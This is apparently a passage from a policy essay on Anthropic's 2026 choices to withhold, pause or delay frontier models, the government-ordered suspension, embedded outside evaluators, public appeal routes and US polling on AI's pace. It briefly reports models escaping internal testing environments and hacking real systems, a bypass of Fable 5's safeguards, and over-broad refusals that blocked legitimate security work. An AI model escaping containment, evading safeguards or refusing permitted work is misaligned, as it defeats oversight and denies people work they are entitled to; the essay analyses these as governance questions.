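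Critics mainly objected that Anthropic, a private company, was making "unilateral decisions" about which infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooked the software that runs a hospital, the patients would suffer the consequences without having had any say. The choice of partners also affected competition. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were launch partners, so a smaller rival would have had to explain to its customers why it didn't have the same tool.

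Anthropic can answer that somebody had to choose quickly, and that every additional user increased the chance of a leak. Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits, a requirement to publish overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, but they didn't ask Anthropic to make the model widely available. Anthropic could have published its false-alarm rate without giving anybody the model.

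On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security standards first. The additions partly answered the complaint about neglected industries. Anthropic also explained its choices a little, estimating that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it gives more weight to how many people are affected than to how severely each is harmed. A company whose insulin pumps keep 200,000 people alive would look unimportant by this measure, though an attack on it could be far worse for each person than an attack on a social network. Someone at such a company might well have argued for a different measure if Anthropic had asked for comments before choosing.

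Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would eventually need such tools, so the roughly 200 it had admitted were at most 0.1% of the total. But its partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Admitting thousands more people might only have added to the backlog. This argument is separate from the one about misuse, and it would stop applying if repairs caught up.

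A week later Anthropic introduced two more models, offering Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 only to its Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic had said that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. Fable 5's safeguards were evidently strong but seem to have been less precise, since Anthropic said many users found them too broad. An honest security worker could use the model, but it might refuse to help with her job.

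In October Anthropic expanded a programme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to models that block fewer requests. Letting them apply is fairer than making them wait for Anthropic to notice them, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

### When the government withdrew the models

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it couldn't reliably apply a nationality rule in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the models were off the market for twenty days.

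Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company believed somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government hadn't published anything that would let outsiders check the company's account.

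The same statement accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the legal process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Anthropic's own refusals don't fully meet this standard. The company published some technical facts about Mythos Preview, but a hospital left out in April could have made much the same complaint about transparency that Anthropic made in June.

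The government had overruled a decision to release a model, but overruling a decision to withhold one would be much harder without an emergency power like the one Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic in February.

### The November pause and delay

On 30 November Amodei published an essay that described several kinds of restraint, which some headlines conflated. The table lists them separately, based on *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

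| What Anthropic did | Whom it affects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Paused the general release of new frontier models | Customers and the public | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Limited the internal use of one frontier model | Its own staff | While it tested the model and strengthened its controls |
| Delayed the initial training of its next model | Anyone who would have used that model | At least six weeks |
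| Promised not to use new frontier models at once to improve later ones | Its own researchers | 14 days for each model |

Misuse classifiers are programs that look for harmful requests and answers so that the company can block them. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic's were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. This is a better reason than a vague appeal to safety because it makes clear what has to change before the pause ends. But only Anthropic can tell when the classifiers are good enough, unless it publishes the standard and the test results.

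Customers who wanted a new model lost little from the pause, because they could still use Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This made Anthropic more like a bookshop than it had been in April, when the organisations it turned away may have had no equally good alternative. Anthropic also may not have been refusing the public as a whole, since many people tell pollsters that they want AI to develop more slowly.

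The training delay has a different purpose. Lotz reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values, and to secure its weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

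Anthropic postponed one training run by six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would delay the arrival of dangerous abilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic didn't stop its research, so it can make up most of the lost time.

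The group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic applied it throughout the time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't independent support for it.

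Critics who want AI to develop much more slowly found these measures feeble. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said that Amodei was offering to slow down to 85. That criticism is fair to the 14-day wait, which is meant as a speed limit, but less fair to the six-week training delay. The delay could be worthwhile if Anthropic's weights are much harder to steal by the end, even if the next model is hardly late, so people should judge it by what Anthropic can show it has fixed.

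### Whether Anthropic gains from its restraint

In September, Amodei had called on the industry to slow down and suggested rules for doing so. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) argued that the proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. For example, Amodei wanted the government to require tests that Anthropic already ran, a requirement that would impose new costs mainly on its rivals. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it came second to his commercial ambitions, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public."

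A sincere company would probably propose similar rules, though. If safety tests are expensive and only Anthropic runs them, it will want its rivals to run them too, whether it cares about safety or only about its costs. The proposals are therefore weak evidence of its motives. Steps it takes alone are better evidence, because its rivals don't have to match them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The company's refusal to change its Pentagon contract supports this claim. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI policy commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

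Anthropic gave up sales to everyone outside the programme when it withheld Mythos Preview, and it offered its partners a lot of free use. But some of the world's richest companies got used to relying on its model, and "too dangerous to release" is very good advertising. Anthropic doesn't publish what it expected to lose or gain, so outsiders can't tell which was larger.

The training delay was also less of a sacrifice than it first appears. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, according to Lotz, but if the AI Futures Project is right that Anthropic can make up most of the time, the company probably won't lose much of its lead. It might still lose some customers next year if a rival launches a better model during those weeks.

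Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reported. The company had gone public only that month, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before the essay, according to the Reuters figures in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

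A single day's trading doesn't prove that the delay was profitable. Rumours that spread that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have moved the price, and Amodei couldn't have been sure how investors would react. But a company that cares only about its share price could easily make an announcement that investors like, so this one is weaker evidence of good motives than the Pentagon refusal. It would have been stronger evidence if Anthropic had announced the delay before selling the shares, when a bad reaction could have cost it billions.

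The rise might also mean that investors think security is good for business, since a stolen model or a serious accident could ruin the company. That would be good news, because Anthropic would have a financial reason to be careful whatever its other motives. It would be less reassuring in cases where being careful costs money.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would also give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

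Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started work. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic said that independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

Six METR employees now have desks, equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company can't veto their conclusions. But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can make them remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish. Some secrecy is necessary, since a report shouldn't explain how to steal a model. Readers still need to know whether the missing findings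 would have changed their minds, and METR could at least tell them that.

Critics doubt that these evaluators are independent. Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors have power because the law puts them in the banks. He also thought that evaluators who sat beside Anthropic's staff, did similar work and earned a fifth as much would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal.

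In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) added that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw.

Another worry is that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said, when it announced the deal, that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is big enough not to depend on one client, but consulting firms generally like to keep their clients. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between the AI industry and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve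 evaluation organisations, through donors and people's former jobs.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's conflict-of-interest rules miss recent jobs at the company, past consulting work and pending job offers, and let donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The rules also can't stop an evaluator from worrying that a harsh report will mean no invitation next time. The forum could close most of these gaps by changing its rules, but removing that worry requires someone other than the company to decide who gets access.

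The best evidence that METR doesn't only want to please Anthropic is a review it published before it began working inside the company. Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

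That review is decent evidence that METR is honest, but the critics are right that METR has little power. If it finds something alarming, it can tell the public, but Anthropic can carry on anyway or end the arrangement. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators, and Lifland supports the idea despite disagreeing with much else in the essay. Such a law would address the threat of removal, but not the friendships or the pay.

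Even perfectly independent evaluators would mostly check whether Anthropic takes too much risk. Nobody has asked them to find out which hospitals went without Mythos Preview or what happened to those hospitals. Maskin and Tirole found that accountability works well when people can learn whether a decision was right. To learn that about Anthropic's decisions, evaluators would have to examine refusals as well as releases.

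### Who could appeal

People who think Anthropic was wrong to withhold a model can complain to it, write articles or buy from someone else. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public should have more formal ways to challenge a company's decisions. They define the public as people outside the company who depend on its products, are affected by them or have an interest in how it deploys them. That would include a hospital that wants the model and patients whom its misuse could hurt.

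The company usually chooses the questions in a consultation, but someone who contests a decision can raise a subject the company would prefer to avoid. Cohen and Suzor think the chance of such a challenge gives companies a reason to listen.

They set out three conditions. People need to be able to organise, because few individuals have the time or expertise to take on a large company alone. Most existing appeals are for individual complaints, such as a user's request to restore a deleted post, and group lawsuits are possible only if the company has violated a legal right. Where people have no formal route, companies tend to listen to the groups that bring in the most money.

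A developer also has to divide power, so that someone other than the person who makes a decision can review it. For example, a drug company might require its chief executive to sign off before a production manager can overrule a failed quality test. Anthropic divides power to some extent through a trust that controls several seats on its board. But a board usually has no reason to hear from a hospital that didn't get a model. Reviewers also need protection from dismissal, since technology companies have closed several ethics boards that became inconvenient.

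People need information from sources other than the company. The lack of it was the main difficulty with Mythos Preview, because nobody could seriously dispute its danger without knowing how often the model was wrong.

If 40 rural hospitals had wanted to challenge their exclusion in April, they could have written a joint letter, but Anthropic would have been judging its own decision using evidence the hospitals couldn't see. An outside panel could have reviewed that evidence in confidence and checked whether the company had applied its criteria fairly. The panel might have agreed with Anthropic or told it to admit one organisation that could test medical equipment for all 40.

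Appeals also have drawbacks. A four-month appeal is nearly useless if other companies will have a similar model in six months. A criminal could also appeal by posing as a security researcher. Cohen and Suzor suggest objective criteria for who may bring a case, and accept that not every decision should be equally open to challenge. Anthropic could also decide first and let a panel review the decision within weeks, much as California's utilities must report on a power shutoff after it happens.

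The panel would also need to hear from people who want a model withheld, or it would only push towards release. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. If that body also decided who got access, Anthropic would no longer be judging appeals against its own decisions.

### Models that only Anthropic uses

None of this helps much with models that a company uses but doesn't sell. Anthropic can refuse to release a model while its own staff use it every day. The 14-day wait applies only to research meant to improve the abilities of future models, so it doesn't stop employees from using a new model for other work. After two weeks, they can use it for that research too.

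A pause in releases also doesn't remove the danger of accidents inside the company, which can happen without a malicious customer. Johnson notes that models from several companies escaped from internal testing environments in the summer of 2026, and some hacked into real systems. Anthropic recognised this danger when it limited the internal use of one frontier model, but it chose the limits itself and decided when they were no longer necessary.

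A long pause before release could even increase Anthropic's advantage. If its researchers have a much better model than competitors can buy, they can use it to build the next one. Anthropic may have good reasons to test a model internally before selling it, but a company that calls a model too dangerous for others should explain why its own use is safe enough.

Outsiders can't appeal against the use of a model they don't know about. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and would let the government block either step. Until Congress passes a similar law, the six METR employees are among the few outsiders who can see what Anthropic does with a model it won't sell.

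## Polls that ask developers to slow down

When pollsters ask Americans about AI in general, most want it to develop more slowly, whereas GPT-4o's users and the Pentagon wanted AI companies to supply something. Developers have made a few concessions, such as Anthropic's six-week training delay, but they keep building more capable models.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Several pollsters have asked whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports answers from February. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked in March, and YouGov asked for The Economist a few months later. Weimer's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (2026) gives the YouGov sample as 1,604. The newest answers are in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

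| Pollster | Date in 2026 | People asked | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 5,119 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Blue Rose Research | 11 March | 6,594 | 57% | 26% | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 1,604 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The share who said "too slow" may be higher in September because almost everyone in that poll picked one of the three answers, while 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure. Majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too fast, though the Republican majority in September was only 54%. Digital Today's *Sanders says 97 percent of Americans want AI regulation* mentions a Politico survey in which less than a majority, 44%, said "too fast".

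*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 adults surveyed in July and August 2025 wanted developers to stop work on AI that does most tasks better than people until the government regulates it more strictly. The rest split almost evenly, with 16% opposed to a pause and 17% unsure.

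In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, Common Dreams reported. OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on the day of the announcement, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

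Surveys in other countries ask more often about regulation or people's feelings than about pace. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries it covered, with the highest support in China, the UK and the US and the lowest in South Africa and India. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of respondents in Britain said AI products made them nervous, compared with an average of half across 32 countries. People in Asia and Latin America tend to be more enthusiastic. Majority support in the US for slowing down therefore doesn't show that most people worldwide agree, and most of the people a halt would affect live outside the US.

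### Why people use what they want slowed

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. A developer might conclude from this that people don't really mean what they tell pollsters.

The public both uses AI and worries about it, and only a little of this is because the users and the worriers are different people. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 63% of people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 71% of those who hadn't used it at all.

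A better explanation is that one person giving up chatbots doesn't slow the technology. Suppose a student gets $20 worth of help a month from a chatbot but would pay $100 a month for everyone to have slower AI development. If she quits, she loses the $20 worth of help. Even if development slowed in proportion to the number of users who quit, the slowdown from losing one user in 1.2 billion would be worth less than a thousandth of a cent a month to her. She can sensibly keep her subscription and vote for a pause. Similarly, a fisherman who wants a catch limit keeps fishing until there is one, because otherwise the other boats will take the fish.

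People may also like the chatbot they have and want the next one to come later. Some have little choice about using AI, since an employee may fall behind if colleagues all use it and they don't. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for work.

People are also more hopeful about AI's effect on themselves than on everyone else. In the YouGov poll, 37% expected AI to affect their own lives positively and 35% negatively. For the economy, the figures were 17% and 41%. The pharmacist who wanted fewer refusals for herself and stricter rules for everyone else thought in much the same way.

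Heavy use is therefore good evidence that people value today's chatbots, but poor evidence of how fast they want developers to build new ones. It is relevant to proposals to withdraw existing models, but a pause in developing new ones needn't involve that.

### How much the polls show

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. They preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, effectively a pause, to no regulation by 63% to 17%. But they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Many people who support a pause when a poll offers no other policy would probably prefer mandatory standards without a pause.

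Some sponsors of these polls have taken a position on slowing AI development. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in 2023, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Before answering, respondents read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that advanced AI could bring great benefits, so the description wasn't entirely one-sided.

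Sponsorship probably doesn't explain the result, because Verasight paid for its own poll and found about the same support. But Verasight began its question by saying that "some experts" had proposed a pause, and didn't include any expert's reason for opposing one.

Nearly three-quarters of respondents in the Bryson Gillette survey also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have supported both that and an immediate pause. They may have wanted the pause first and slow development afterwards, or just agreed with anything that sounded careful.

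The question about pace doesn't include any downside to slowing down. Some pollsters have added one, and most respondents still chose caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 8 in 10 preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found much the same among 1,741 registered voters.

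These results are strong evidence against the view that the public has forgotten about China. But in Gallup's survey, 79% also said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many people want both a slowdown and a US lead. None of these questions asked whether respondents would still want a slowdown if it meant waiting two more years for a cancer drug. A deliberative poll could ask people this and give them a weekend to think about it.

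People also have different reasons for saying "too fast". A truck driver in Minnesota interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Delaying a model to make it more secure wouldn't address that worry. Only 22% of YouGov's respondents agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, and 50% disagreed. Developers who slow down only to prevent a catastrophe may not be addressing what most of these people are worried about.

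Many people don't feel strongly about AI. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. It is hard to know what people mean when they say they think extinction is likely but don't name AI as a top issue.

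Still, people aren't answering at random. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,241 people some of the same questions in early 2026 and again that summer. On a scale from 0 (earlier answers don't help predict later ones) to 1 (they predict them perfectly), answers about AI's expected effect on the country scored 0.64, which is fairly stable. The centre didn't test the question about pace.

Voters disagree most about who should be in charge. In the Fox News poll, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten weren't confident that companies would develop it responsibly.

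The public has given no clear instruction about who should slow AI down, but that doesn't mean each developer should decide for itself. Only 16% of Gallup's respondents wanted every company to write its own rules, while 54% wanted the government to write them and 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set.

Together, the polls are good evidence that most Americans want more caution and binding rules, but much weaker evidence that most want developers to stop.

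### Why developers won't stop

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

Amodei wants to go more slowly. In his September essay he argued that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Altman and Musk responded favourably to his plan, according to Karpf. So the leaders of three big developers have accepted part of what the public asks for, at least in principle.

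Rivals are the most obvious obstacle to a halt. If one company stops, its customers and researchers can go to another, and AI may arrive almost as soon. The student keeps her subscription for this reason, but she is only one user in more than a billion. The reason is less convincing from a company like Anthropic, which is one of a handful of leading developers, because others might follow it. The argument also supports a law that stops all developers at once. Amodei says some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without the government's help, which is another reason to ask for such a law.

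Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because a national law wouldn't stop China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were racing the US to superintelligence. But a government could race in secret, or start racing once its rival had stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that, whatever China's present plans, self-interest could lead governments to agree on a moratorium as they come to see uncontrolled AI as more harmful to themselves.

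Lifland thinks the US should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei could answer that the pause would have shrunk the US lead. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short anyway, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which only an international deal could allow.

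Slowing down would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a delay to useful AI could mean the same for other families. Such losses are easy to overlook, like the deaths of patients waiting for the FDA to approve a good drug. Still, the public seems aware of the benefits. In a survey early in 2026, 57% expected AI to help medical research, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

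Most of the disagreement is about whether developers can build much more powerful AI safely in the time they have. If they can, a halt would mainly delay cures; otherwise, neither the hope of cures nor competition with China is a good reason to continue. Not everyone at Anthropic is confident that developers can do it safely. Common Dreams reported that Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment research, said the risk from present models was low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

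### Counting demand the same way in both directions

A developer that cites public demand when it releases a product should explain why it gives less weight to public demand for restraint. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days because some users were upset. If their complaints were a good reason to restore a model, the preference of nearly two-thirds of Americans for restraint is at least some reason to build the next one more slowly.

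OpenAI could reply that restoring GPT-4o was cheap and mostly affected the people who had asked for it. That distinction is fair, but it implies that the opinions of non-users should count for more in deciding how fast to build, because new frontier models may harm people who never use them.

The speed at which people answer polls is a weak reason to dismiss them. Users also click a thumbs-up in seconds, and OpenAI trained a model on those clicks. A developer can reasonably distrust both kinds of evidence or use both with care, but it shouldn't trust only the kind that favours a launch.

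A developer can also argue that stopping alone would achieve nothing. This may justify continuing for now, but not lobbying against a rule that would also bind its rivals. Anthropic does better than a company that simply opposes regulation, because Amodei has proposed laws that would slow the whole industry, though not halt it.

The same test applies to a developer that withholds a model and cites polls as evidence of public support. It would have to explain why it can still train a stronger model, or use one internally, despite the same polls. It would also have to account for respondents' other answers. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, so a company can't treat their caution as permission to set the rules itself.

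If a developer would use its next launch announcement to mention that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too slowly, it should say publicly what it makes of the actual finding, which is the reverse. Amodei wrote in September that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that more time for public deliberation would be good. Anthropic could act on that by saying in advance what it would change if an informed public still wanted it to stop.
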